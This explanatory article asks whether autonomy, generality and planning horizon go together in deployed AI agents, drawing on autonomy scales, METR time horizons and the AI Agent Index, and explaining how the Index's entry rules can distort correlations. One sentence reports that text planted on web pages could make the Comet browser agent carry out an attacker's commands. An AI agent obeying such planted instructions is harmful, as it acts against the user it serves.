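# Do autonomy, generality and planning horizon go together in deployed AI agents?

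## What are autonomy, generality and planning horizon, and what would it mean for them to go together?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, search the web, send messages or operate other software, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. People use them to write programs, answer customers and compile research. Some agents stop for approval before every action, while others run for an hour unattended. They also range from agents that handle one kind of request to agents that take on nearly any office task. It is an open question whether the agents with the least supervision also do the widest range of work and follow the longest plans.

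Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving what it does. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs on a timer while its owner is at work is highly autonomous. Generality is the range of tasks and domains a system can handle. A chatbot that translates a menu, explains a tax form and drafts a complaint to the landlord is far more general than the vacuum cleaner, although it does nothing until someone types. Planning horizon is the length of the course of action a system plans and carries out. Booking a family holiday requires a longer planning horizon than booking a taxi, because the system has to settle the dates before it books the flights, and book the flights before the hotel.

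*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of four characteristics that raise a system's agency, "particularly in combination": underspecification (it can reach a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact (no human stands between its actions and the world), goal-directedness, and long-term planning. In their example, a user doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues left autonomy off the list because they thought the word lumps several things together. They point out that many factory robots are highly autonomous but never act outside the factory. They also quote a robotics definition of autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator "for a protracted period of ...".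 Scoring autonomy that way ties it to horizon from the start, because the definition already includes a length of time.

Later lists of attributes vary. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, found that only one author used the name "temporal coherence" for an attribute. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a public catalogue of deployed agents, uses "autonomy" to mean only technical automation without a human in the loop.

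### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Their scale goes by the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on the technology, they hold the model, the tools and the environment fixed and run the same request, a research report on the use of generative AI, through all five:

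- L1, operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a document or completes a line of code when the user wants it.
- L2, collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part at any time.
- L3, consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, and checks with the user on which literature to explore. The user can comment or pause the run but cannot take the controls.
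- L4, approver. The agent displays its plan without asking for feedback. It comes back only when something blocks it, such as a login screen, or when an action needs a signature.
- L5, observer. The agent delivers the finished report. The user can read the activity log and has an emergency off-switch.

A capable agent can therefore run at low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action. An agent that can do very little can also run at high autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running all day in the background of an application with nobody checking its sums.

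The scale has two weaknesses for anyone who wants to correlate it with something else. First, its level descriptions refer to planning horizon. At L1 the user keeps the long-term planning, at L3 the agent works "over extended time horizons", and at L5 over "long time horizons". A researcher who assigns levels from those descriptions will tend to put long-running systems near the top, and will then find that autonomy and horizon go together. Second, the test that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose for assigning levels depends on capability, which the scale was supposed to leave out. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds more and more user involvement until the agent passes a threshold. The least involvement that suffices fixes the level, so a better model gets a higher level because it needs less help.

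### Four dimensions and their gradations

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a wider scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which *Nature* published in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. They compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and drew out four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They rate each on a scale from 0 to 5. The "principal" in the table is the person or group for whom the system acts.

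| Level | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes, changes nothing | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates a single task; all else under direct oversight | Constrained impact, simulated setting | One goal, by a direct route | One specific task, such as one game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; principal ready to take over | Constrained impact, mediated setting; or intermediate, simulated | One goal, by a more complex sequence of actions | A closely related set of tasks |
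| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs input on critical decisions | Constrained, physical; intermediate, mediated; or comprehensive, simulated | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Intermediate, physical; or comprehensive, mediated | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most human cognitive domains |
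| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Comprehensive, physical | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy is an agent's power to change its environment. It depends on how much the agent can change and whether it acts in a simulation, in the world through human intermediaries ("mediated"), or directly in physical space. A program that recommends trades and one that executes them may be equally autonomous and general but differ greatly in efficacy.

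Some datasets have no column for planning horizon and record goal complexity instead. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel noticed that some definitions of an agent stress long-term planning while others accept any goal, however quickly the agent reaches it, and they chose goal complexity as the underlying trait. It covers how far a goal breaks into subgoals, constraints of the form "achieve X without letting Y happen", and trade-offs between objectives. A short task can score high on it, so these datasets measure something slightly different from planning horizon.

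Their autonomy scale, which they adapted from the one for self-driving cars, partly measures something close to generality. A.1 covers a single automated task, A.2 a range of tasks, and A.5 all tasks. They also define autonomy as a capacity to act without external control, whereas Feng, McDonald and Zhang refer to what the developer designed. A powerful agent that must ask before every click therefore ranks low on the five user roles, but one could argue that it belongs higher on the A scale.

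### Four measures of horizon

How long an agent can work can be measured in at least four ways, and the results can differ by orders of magnitude for the same system. Suppose an agent repairs a fault in a program. It takes 40 actions and works for 12 minutes without interruption, on a task that would take a programmer three hours. It has to find the cause of the fault before choosing among fixes that depend on that cause.

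The agent takes 40 steps before a person intervenes. If the user switches on approval for every action, that number falls to one, though the plan and the result stay the same. The measure therefore reflects autonomy as much as planning horizon. It also depends on how a step is defined, since one agent may write a whole file in a single action and another may write it line by line.

Elapsed running time is 12 minutes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures it in its coding agent, Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Faster models and subagents (helper agents that work in parallel) shorten the run, while more ambitious requests lengthen it.

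Human working time is three hours. This is what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, means by "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success, which in its simplest form is

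P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Work counts as one long task only if its parts are connected, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks.

In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, one of its main authors at METR (2026) rejected the common reading of h as the time an agent can run by itself, and stressed how rough the figures are. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. h also depends on the domain as well as the system. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A general agent therefore has many horizons, and anyone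 who lists a single one for it in a catalogue has chosen a domain, perhaps without realizing it.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also ran short of long tasks, and by May 2026 it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. An update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

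Depth of planning is how many layers a plan has and how much each decision depends on earlier ones, regardless of how long the task takes. Sorting ten thousand invoices, for example, can take all night but involve almost no depth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe three layers, with broad goals at the top, subgoals in the middle and executable actions at the bottom. They suggest using the length of a plan, compared with what people need, as a stand-in for complexity.

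Mixing the measures can lead to wrong conclusions. Anthropic compares METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own records, where the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile about 42 minutes. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, but still takes them as a sign that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may well be right, and Anthropic has other evidence for it, but the longest turns are weak support. METR reports that agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and an agent seven times as fast would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes.

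### What a correlation is, and what it is a correlation of

Two traits correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other. The usual coefficient runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. Levels such as L1 to L5 are ordered but not evenly spaced, so correlating ranks is safer. If five imaginary agents rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on autonomy and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on generality, the rank correlation is 0.8. That is strong, but the more autonomous agent is still the less general one in two of the ten pairs.

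The result depends on the unit of analysis, which may be a product, a configuration of that product, a session with one user, a tool, or a single action. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn that off, so it gives at least two data points if the unit is a configuration. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise say that the profile of one underlying model can change greatly with its tools and environment. Anthropic had to use two units in one study. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for customers who build their own agents on its models it could only look at individual tool calls, because it had no reliable way to join them into sessions.

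Some correlations can't be studied with some units of analysis. A single tool call, for example, has no range of tasks, so generality can't meaningfully vary between calls. Changing the unit can also reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose one product handles quick errands under close supervision and another handles long projects under loose supervision. Autonomy and planning horizon are then positively correlated across the products. But if users of each product supervise their longest jobs most closely, the two are negatively correlated within each product.

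### Three claims

The claim that the three traits "go together" can mean three things. The weakest way to deny it is to say that the traits are separable in principle, which a single possible system is enough to show. The unsupervised calculator has autonomy without generality. A chess program looks many moves ahead but can do nothing else, so it has a long planning horizon without generality. Autonomy and planning horizon are harder to separate, and whether they can be separated depends on how horizon is measured. An agent that planned a month-long project but waited for approval at every step would seem to have a long horizon and low autonomy. But if horizon is the number of steps before a person intervenes, that agent has a horizon of one, and the two traits are barely separable even in principle.

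The claim that the traits correlate across today's systems is about the whole population of systems, so a few examples can neither establish nor refute it. Testing it requires a sample that does not favour certain combinations of traits. The traits can be separable and still correlate, as height and weight do.

The claim that the three traits rise together over time is different, and testing it requires scoring agents on the same scale at several dates. Suppose four agents in one year score 1 or 2 on autonomy and on generality, with one agent for each combination, and four agents a year later score 3 or 4, again with one for each combination. Both traits have risen, but the correlation between them within each year is zero. Pooling all eight agents without regard to year gives a correlation of 0.8.

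Much of the policy debate depends on which of these claims is true. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, which assumes that developers can limit autonomy and still get useful work from a system. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes ceilings on agency and separate limits for particular domains. To measure agency, it splits it into preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. A regulator could measure one trait and infer the rest if the traits always rose and fell together. But if developers can give a system one trait without the others, a single score for how "agentic" it is will be misleading. A background calculator with autonomy 5 and generality 1 has the same average as an on-demand assistant with autonomy 1 and generality 5,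 though the calculator needs monitoring while it runs unattended and the assistant needs checks in every field where people might use it.

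## What does the AI Agent Index show about different kinds of agent?

Checking whether the three traits correlate across today's systems requires a list of systems scored on each trait. The AI Agent Index has scores only for autonomy, but its descriptions of what each product is for and what it can act on give some idea of generality.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues, covers 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. It grades their autonomy on the L1 to L5 scale, which Feng helped devise. The team used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then kept the prominent general-purpose products that met a minimum standard of agency. For each product, they filled in 45 fields, such as subscription price and emergency stop, using documentation, demos and other public material. They asked the developers for corrections but ran no experiments. They found no public information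 for 227 of the 1,350 entries, most often in the fields on safety and on how the agents interact with other systems.

The 2024 edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, was broader, with 67 entries, some of them from academic research groups. Its *Further Details* page lists the categories as software, computer use, universal, research, robotics and other. Most of the systems specialised in software engineering or computer use. The categories give a rough idea of generality, because they separate "universal" agents from specialists. Long-term planning was one of the four characteristics, borrowed from Chan and colleagues, that guided the choice of systems. The 2024 edition covers a wider range of generality than the 2025 edition, but it has no L1 to L5 autonomy grades to compare with its categories, because the scale came out some months after Casper's team had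 finished. The 2025 edition added the grades and left out specialist products such as GitHub Copilot.

### Autonomy by product type

Staufer and colleagues sort the 30 products by how people use them. The 12 chat applications mostly get autonomy levels of L1 to L3. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, for example, carry out one set of actions in response to a user's message, then wait for the next message. The five browser agents, which operate a web browser or in some cases a whole phone or computer, get L4 to L5. After giving them a task, the user has few chances to steer them.

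The 13 enterprise platforms let a business build its own agents, and they get separate autonomy levels for designing an agent and for running it. Design is L1 to L2. An employee lays out the workflow, chooses the actions and sets a trigger, sometimes with help from an AI assistant. Once the agent is running, it often operates at L3 to L5. A new email or a database change can trigger it, and nobody takes part in the task itself.

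The AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* page grades the design stage on Google's platform L1 to L2 because the user has full control over the design. It grades the "resulting agents" L3 to L5, which handle multi-step tasks and may not ask for feedback unless someone prompts them to. The higher grade is the relevant one for deployed agents, since the lower one doesn't measure how closely anyone supervises the agent after it is designed.

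The ranges for each type are also less exact than they appear. Staufer and colleagues name two browser agents that allow no human involvement during a run, Perplexity's Comet and a product called Browser Use, but the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise product. They also name six of the 13 enterprise platforms as running agents without human involvement.

Chat applications fit their range, L1 to L3, less well than the other types fit theirs. Two of them, Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, reach L4. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page for 2025 counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", and the few it names include both of these and OpenAI's Codex, another chat application. L1 to L3 accurately describes an ordinary chatbot, but not all 12 chat applications.

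### Range of use and range of action

The Index has no grade for generality. Its closest field is advertised use, which Staufer and colleagues took from the developers' own descriptions. Developers advertise 12 of the 30 products, including both chat applications and enterprise platforms, for research and synthesising information. They advertise 11, mostly enterprise platforms, for automating business workflows in areas such as sales, support, personnel and IT. For seven products, mainly browser agents, they emphasise tasks like filling in forms, ordering and booking.

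The index also records each agent's action space, meaning what it can do to its surroundings. All five browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages. Four command-line agents edit files and run terminal commands. Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms act by updating records in connected customer databases. Enterprise agents tend to have tighter limits on their actions than the other types.

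Seven entries show how the autonomy grades line up with these descriptions:

| Product | Type | Autonomy | Use | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat | L1–L2 | Summaries, code, web search, data analysis, images | Returns text and images |
| Gemini | Chat | L1–L2 | Knowledge synthesis, images, learning | Returns text; runs code in a sandbox |
| Claude Code | Chat | L1–L4 | Coding | Edits files, runs commands, uses connected tools |
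| ChatGPT Agent | Chat | L2–L4 | Complex tasks "from start to finish" | Uses a browser and a restricted terminal |
| Comet | Browser | L4–L5 | Email, shopping, finances, travel | Acts in the browser |
| Gemini Enterprise | Enterprise | L1–L2 in design, L3–L5 running | Data and resources for business teams | Uses data sources and tools such as Gmail and Jira |
| HubSpot Breeze | Enterprise | L1–L3 in design, L5 running | Business workflows | Uses internal databases and company tools |

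In the table, there seems to be a trade-off between generality and autonomy. ChatGPT and Gemini handle a very wide range of subjects but are rated L1 to L2, while a Breeze agent that reacts to changes in a company's database can reach L5. A plausible reason is that a company is more comfortable leaving an agent alone if it knows in advance what will trigger the agent and which records it can access. A general chatbot gets all sorts of vague requests and often has to ask the user what they want.

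Staufer and colleagues do not make this argument, and they report no correlation among autonomy, generality and planning horizon. Their data supports the trade-off only weakly, partly because an agent with few possible actions can still be general. The Index describes ChatGPT as able to return only text and images, which gives it fewer actions than Breeze, but ChatGPT covers far more subjects.

An enterprise platform can also be much more general than any one agent on it. A company might build one agent for sales and another for IT support on the same platform. Twelve of the 13 platforms support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools, so customers can often extend their agents. Staufer and colleagues graded the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, which may be broader than the simple record-updating agents that make enterprise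 products look narrow.

The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* page justifies the low autonomy grade of L1 to L2 partly by noting that the tasks people assign are "often narrow in scope", and that the user does the planning when a job is more complex. The *Gemini* page gives the same reasons in nearly the same words. ChatGPT is therefore general in that it handles many kinds of task, but those tasks are often small. This looks more like evidence that low autonomy goes with a short planning horizon than evidence that generality limits autonomy. Even then, the link partly reflects the grading method, because the annotators considered task size when they set the autonomy grade.

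Browser agents don't fit the trade-off. Perplexity advertises Comet for "everything that can be delegated", yet Comet has one of the highest grades in the Index.

The correlation between generality and autonomy changes sign depending on which autonomy grades we use for enterprise agents and how we rank the product types by generality. If we rank chat applications as the most general, followed by browser agents and then enterprise agents, and use the grades for running enterprise agents, then browser agents come first on autonomy, enterprise agents second and chat applications last. The rank correlation is −0.5. With the design grades, enterprise agents drop to last place on autonomy and the correlation becomes +0.5. It is also +0.5 if we keep the running grades but rank browser agents as more general than chat applications. The Index's summary by product type provides only these three data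 points, which are far too few to estimate a correlation.

### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and HubSpot Breeze

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* examines one product of each type in more detail. Staufer and colleagues chose three products of public interest from different companies, so these are examples rather than a representative sample.

ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with its own browser and a terminal that has limited network access. OpenAI advertises it for jobs such as booking appointments and making slideshows. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page grades it L2 to L4, based on how the user and the agent can interact during a task. The user can take over the browser and hand it back, which is typical of L2. The agent can ask for feedback, as at L3, and in some cases it carries on without an answer, as at L4. It still needs the user for certain steps, such as checking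 out a shopping cart. One agent can therefore move between levels within a single job, depending on what the job involves and whether the user replies.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT Agent as a separate mode and replaced it with a cloud browser, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, a page in AI Agent Store's directory of AI products. Users may still have to finish some steps themselves.

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent. Staufer and colleagues found no approval step for sensitive operations in Comet, whereas ChatGPT Agent has one. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* page states that the user can stop the agent at any time but has no real opportunity to give feedback or take over while it works. The annotators could not decide between L4 and L5 because they never saw Comet ask for approval and could not tell whether it asks only in rare circumstances or never asks.

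Breeze, from the business software company HubSpot, lets customers create agents by filling in templates, without writing code. The Index rates its autonomy at L1 to L3 while a customer is designing an agent. Actions need approval by default, but customers can decide which ones do. Agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without approval, and the Index rates these at L5. They work mainly with internal databases and company tools, which limits their effect on the outside world.

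Comet and Breeze have similar autonomy grades but very different scope. Comet can open any page on the web, including hostile ones, and in 2025 security researchers found that text planted on a web page could make it carry out an attacker's commands. A Breeze agent works on a company's own records. Once running, it has a slightly higher grade than Comet, which is one of the broadest products in the Index. ChatGPT Agent is also broad but has a lower grade than either. If the whole Index looked like Comet and Breeze, autonomy would give almost no information about generality.

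### One product at several levels

Differences within a product can be as large as differences between types. Staufer and colleagues give the example of a chat application that is L1 in its ordinary mode and L3 to L5 in its "deep research" mode, which gathers sources and writes a report. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page shows a similar range. In plan mode, Claude Code is much like a simple chatbot. With automatic approval switched on, it can plan and take many steps with different tools before returning to the user, and its grade rises to L4. This three-level range is as wide as the gap between ChatGPT's highest grade and Comet's.

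A user can raise Claude Code from L1 to L4 by changing a setting. The setting changes whether a person has to approve the agent's actions, but the product remains a coding agent with the same files and tools. This weakens the idea that broad products have low autonomy because they are broad. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argued that developers can choose autonomy separately from capability, and here the user makes part of that choice.

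Comparisons between agents also depend on which setting is used. Claude Code's L4 grade applies to a setting that users have to turn on, whereas Comet works at L4 to L5 as soon as it has a task. Using each product's highest grade puts Claude Code close to Comet, but using the default puts them much further apart. The Index records approval requirements as well as autonomy levels, so a researcher could separate the two cases, but it doesn't record how many people use each setting.

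In OpenAI's products, greater autonomy sometimes comes with more generality and sometimes with less. The Index lists the same models for ChatGPT and ChatGPT Agent but rates their autonomy at L1 to L2 and L2 to L4 respectively. ChatGPT Agent can operate websites as well as answer questions, so it can do more kinds of task with less direction. Switching from ordinary chat to deep research also raises autonomy, but it narrows the work to research reports. In both cases, planning horizon probably increases in steps and in running time, because the user leaves more of the work to the system before the next message, though the Index has no measurements of either.

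## How do the Index's entry rules affect the correlations it can show?

The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index seems to show a trade-off between generality and autonomy, with broad chat products such as ChatGPT graded lower on autonomy than narrower enterprise agents. Companies may build agents that way, or the pattern may be a selection effect, caused by the rule for including products in the dataset. Such a rule can weaken a real correlation, create one between unrelated traits, or turn a positive correlation negative.

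### The entry rules

To enter *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a product had to pass all four tests of agency, at least one of three tests of impact, and all three tests of practicality. The agency tests are:

- Autonomy. The agent does most tasks by itself but may need a person for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues took this wording from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and treat it as equivalent to L2 on the scale of user roles.
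- Goal complexity. The agent pursues high-level objectives, such as "make money", by splitting them into subgoals and making decisions that depend on earlier ones. In practice, it has to be reliably capable of three tool calls without a person, starting from a high-level request.
- Environmental interaction. The agent has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- Generality. The agent can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks, at least within a related set.

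The Index's entry requirements for autonomy and goal complexity are fairly low. The autonomy requirement seems to apply to the highest level a product reaches, since ChatGPT and Gemini were included with grades of L1 to L2. The three tool calls required for goal complexity are very few, since an agent fixing a bug can easily make 40.

The goal complexity test counts only the calls an agent can make without a person, so a system that drew up a month-long plan but always stopped for approval would fail. The test therefore excludes systems with a long planning horizon and low autonomy, which would weaken a correlation between the two if they were included.

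A product needs to pass only one of three impact tests, which cover public interest, market significance and developer significance. It passes on public interest if it has at least 10,000 Google searches, estimated from its top five keywords, or at least 20,000 stars from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. It passes on market significance if its developer is worth at least $1 billion. It passes on developer significance if its developer belongs to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, appears in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, or has signed one of two sets of AI safety commitments. Claude Code passes all three tests, with 348,625 searches in its peak month, 50,700 stars and a developer valued at $183 billion. Because one pass is enough, an obscure product from a large company can meet the impact requirement as easily as a famous one.

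The practicality tests require a product to be publicly available, usable off the shelf without software engineering skills, and general-purpose. The last test excludes domain-specific agents, such as those that only write code or do legal analysis. It depends on what a product can do rather than how it is advertised. Claude Code qualifies because it can do other kinds of work by writing and running code. Products therefore face two tests of generality, and the practicality test is the stricter one.

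Staufer and colleagues were studying what developers build and disclose. They wanted to document a few systems in depth, and they chose widely deployed, general-purpose ones because those probably have the greatest impact. They included only public, ready-to-use products so that they could examine them. The resulting sample suits that purpose but may not suit estimating correlations.

### From 95 candidates to 30

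The team narrowed the field before applying the entry rules. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all in research mode, for the most significant agents available, which "should be actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". In a follow-up to Claude, the team explained that this meant having all of a set of capabilities, and that domain-specific agents were fine too. But in another follow-up, it asked for products "used by many people or from notable companies" or much talked about, and said that specialised agents "need to be more significant, eg. even more users". In one prompt to ChatGPT, it asked for coding agents, but only those that could also take non-coding actions.

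The team compared its list of 95 candidates with the 2024 edition, a Princeton leaderboard, and AIAgentsList.com (a directory of more than 600 products), and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. They then screened the candidates against the rules, annotating the ambiguous ones in full before deciding whether to include them. If a company offered both ready-made agents and a tool for building similar ones, they combined the two into one entry. The final Index has 30 entries.

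Staufer and colleagues do not report how many candidates failed each rule, but comparing their candidate list with the 30 names on *The AI Agent Index* website gives some idea. More than a dozen of the candidates missing from the website, including Cursor and Devin, are mainly tools for writing software. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are the only coding tools that were included. Several other missing candidates, such as OpenAI's Agent SDK, look like kits for software engineers. The general-purpose rule therefore probably removed more candidates than the autonomy rule, although a product could have failed several rules.

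### Minimum scores on separate traits

Suppose autonomy and generality have a correlation of 0.6 across all deployed agents, and their scores follow a joint normal distribution (each trait has a bell curve, and the relation between them is a straight line plus random scatter). A catalogue that includes only the agents above average on both traits would then contain about 35% of all agents, and the correlation among them would be only about 0.36. *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density* (2012) derives the formulas used here, which apply to normal distributions with part cut off, for any number of traits.

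This weakening is called range restriction. Much of the original correlation came from the contrast between agents that were low on both traits and agents that were high on both. Without the low group, the agents differ less along the trend but still scatter widely around it.

The size of the effect depends on how high the minimums are. If they are one standard deviation below average, 76% of agents get in and the correlation falls only from 0.6 to 0.48. A minimum on a single trait also weakens the correlation. If agents must be above average on generality but can have any level of autonomy, the correlation falls to about 0.41. If they must be in the top tenth on generality, it falls to about 0.29.

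Range restriction is a familiar problem in university admissions. A university that admits applicants with high exam scores can measure how well those scores predict later marks only among the students it admitted. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, researchers often report the low correlation among admitted students as if it applied to all applicants, a mistake the psychologist Cyril Burt called a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century ago.

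*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes direct restriction, which is selection on the trait itself, from indirect restriction, which is selection on something related to it. For example, Austrian medical schools that admit students solely by an entrance exam directly restrict the range of exam scores. In the Index, the general-purpose rule directly restricts the range of generality. The write-access rule may indirectly restrict the range of autonomy, if agents that can edit files or fill in forms also tend to work with less supervision.

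Setting a separate minimum for each trait does not create a correlation between independent traits. If an agent's generality gives no information about its autonomy, neither does the fact that it met the generality minimum, so the correlation among agents that meet both minimums is still zero. This holds for any distribution.

It requires the traits to be independent, however, and a correlation of zero is not always enough. *Independence Properties of the Truncated Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (2019) considers the joint Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal but has more extreme values. Two traits that are uncorrelated in this distribution become positively correlated once both have to be above average. To see how this can happen, suppose half of all products score +1 or −1 on each trait and the other half score +3 or −3 on each, with each sign decided by a separate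 coin flip. The correlation is zero. But if only products with two positive scores get in, every one of them has either 1 on both traits or 3 on both, and the correlation is perfect.

### Selection on a total score

Suppose someone adds up an agent's autonomy and generality scores and includes the agent if the total is high enough. An agent with low autonomy then gets in only if it is very general, and a narrow agent gets in only if it is very autonomous. The two traits therefore look negatively correlated among the included agents, even if they are unrelated among agents in general.

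For two independent, normally distributed traits with equal spread, the correlation is about −0.47 if the top half by total score get in, and −0.71 if only the top tenth do. Selection reduces the variance of the total but leaves the variance of the difference between the traits alone. If v is the fraction of the total's variance that remains, the correlation among the selected agents is

r = (v − 1) / (v + 1)

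v is 0.363 for the top half and 0.169 for the top tenth. The stricter the selection, the more opposed the traits look. Even a true correlation of 0.6 becomes negative in the top tenth:

| Agents that get in | Correlation if the traits are independent | Correlation if the true value is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.60 |
| Above average on one trait | 0 | 0.41 |
| Above average on both traits | 0 | 0.36 |
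| Top half by total score | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| Top tenth by total score | −0.71 | −0.19 |

Real data can be just as sensitive to the form of the rule. *Analysis of dependence among size, rate and duration in internet flows* (2010) found that correlations between properties of internet traffic differed greatly depending on the type of threshold used to select the traffic. The figures in the table aren't suitable for correcting the Index, because they assume a bell curve and the Index has five autonomy levels, but they give an idea of how large these effects can be.

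Selecting on something that two traits both influence can create a correlation between them. This is called collider bias, or Berkson's paradox, and the "collider" is the thing both traits influence, which here is the total score. The second name comes from Berkson's 1946 paper, *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Catalog of Bias, a reference site on errors in research, describes Berkson's example of gallbladder disease and diabetes among hospital inpatients. Either disease can put a person in hospital, and someone with both has two reasons to be there. Hospital records can therefore show a link between the two diseases that does not exist in the general population.

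The Index's screening rules require a product to pass each agency test separately, rather than adding up its scores. The search for candidates was looser. An AI model looking for "actually agentic" products may well judge them by overall impression, so that high autonomy makes up for a narrow range of uses. A follow-up prompt that demanded all of the capabilities came closer to setting a separate minimum for each, but only Claude received it.

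Popularity is another possible collider. People may search for an agent because it can do many things, or because it can work unattended. If either can make a product popular, a narrow product on a list of popular agents is likely to be unusually autonomous. The Index's requirement that specialised agents have even more users would strengthen this effect.

Suppose there are 400 products, 100 for each combination of generality (general or specialised) and autonomy (high or low). The two traits are unrelated, but users prefer high autonomy, and specialised products need more users to make the list. Say the list includes 60 general products with high autonomy and 40 with low autonomy, along with 20 specialised products with high autonomy and 5 with low autonomy. High autonomy is then more common among the specialised products on the list (80%) than among the general ones (60%), and the correlation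 between generality and autonomy is about −0.17. If users preferred agents that checked with them more often, the correlation could be positive instead.

This effect is probably weaker in the final 30 than among the 95 candidates. The general-purpose rule removed many specialised products, and a product from a billion-dollar company could pass the impact test without being popular.

### Pooling agents with non-agents

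Loose entry rules can also create a correlation that doesn't exist among agents. Suppose a catalogue contains equal numbers of agents and non-agents, such as plain chatbots and simple automations. Within each group, autonomy and generality are unrelated, but the agents average two standard deviations higher on both. The correlation across the whole catalogue is then 0.5.

Suppose agents and non-agents are equally common, and each trait has a variance of 1 within each group. If the group averages are one unit above and one unit below the overall average, the gap between them adds 1 to each trait's variance and gives a covariance of 1. The total variance is then 2, so the correlation is 1/2. The correlation also depends on the proportion of agents, and with nine non-agents for every agent, the same gap produces a correlation of only about 0.26.

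The agency tests exclude non-agents, which removes one source of positive correlation. A researcher might therefore find a much weaker correlation in the Index than in a catalogue of all AI products, even if both were accurate. The correlation in the wider catalogue would mostly reflect differences between agents and non-agents, so it would be little evidence of whether the more autonomous agents are also the more general ones. It therefore makes sense to leave non-agents out when the question is about deployed agents.

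The general-purpose rule can't be defended in the same way, because a coding or legal agent in daily use is a deployed agent, and leaving it out excludes part of the range of generality that the question is about. The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index had no such rule, and most of its systems were specialised.

### Likely effects of each rule

| Rule | Likely effect on the correlations |
|---|---|
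| Autonomy of at least L2 | Slight range restriction; removes non-agents |
| Three autonomous tool calls | Removes non-agents; strengthens the link between autonomy and planning horizon by removing long-horizon systems that always need approval |
| Write access and choice of tools | Removes non-agents; may restrict autonomy indirectly |
| Generality and general purpose | Strong range restriction on generality |
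| Searches or GitHub stars | Possible collider bias |
| Valuable or prominent developer | Favours large companies; weaker collider bias, since few companies owe their value to one agent |
| Publicly available and ready to use | Removes internal agents and developer kits; range restriction if these are unusually autonomous |

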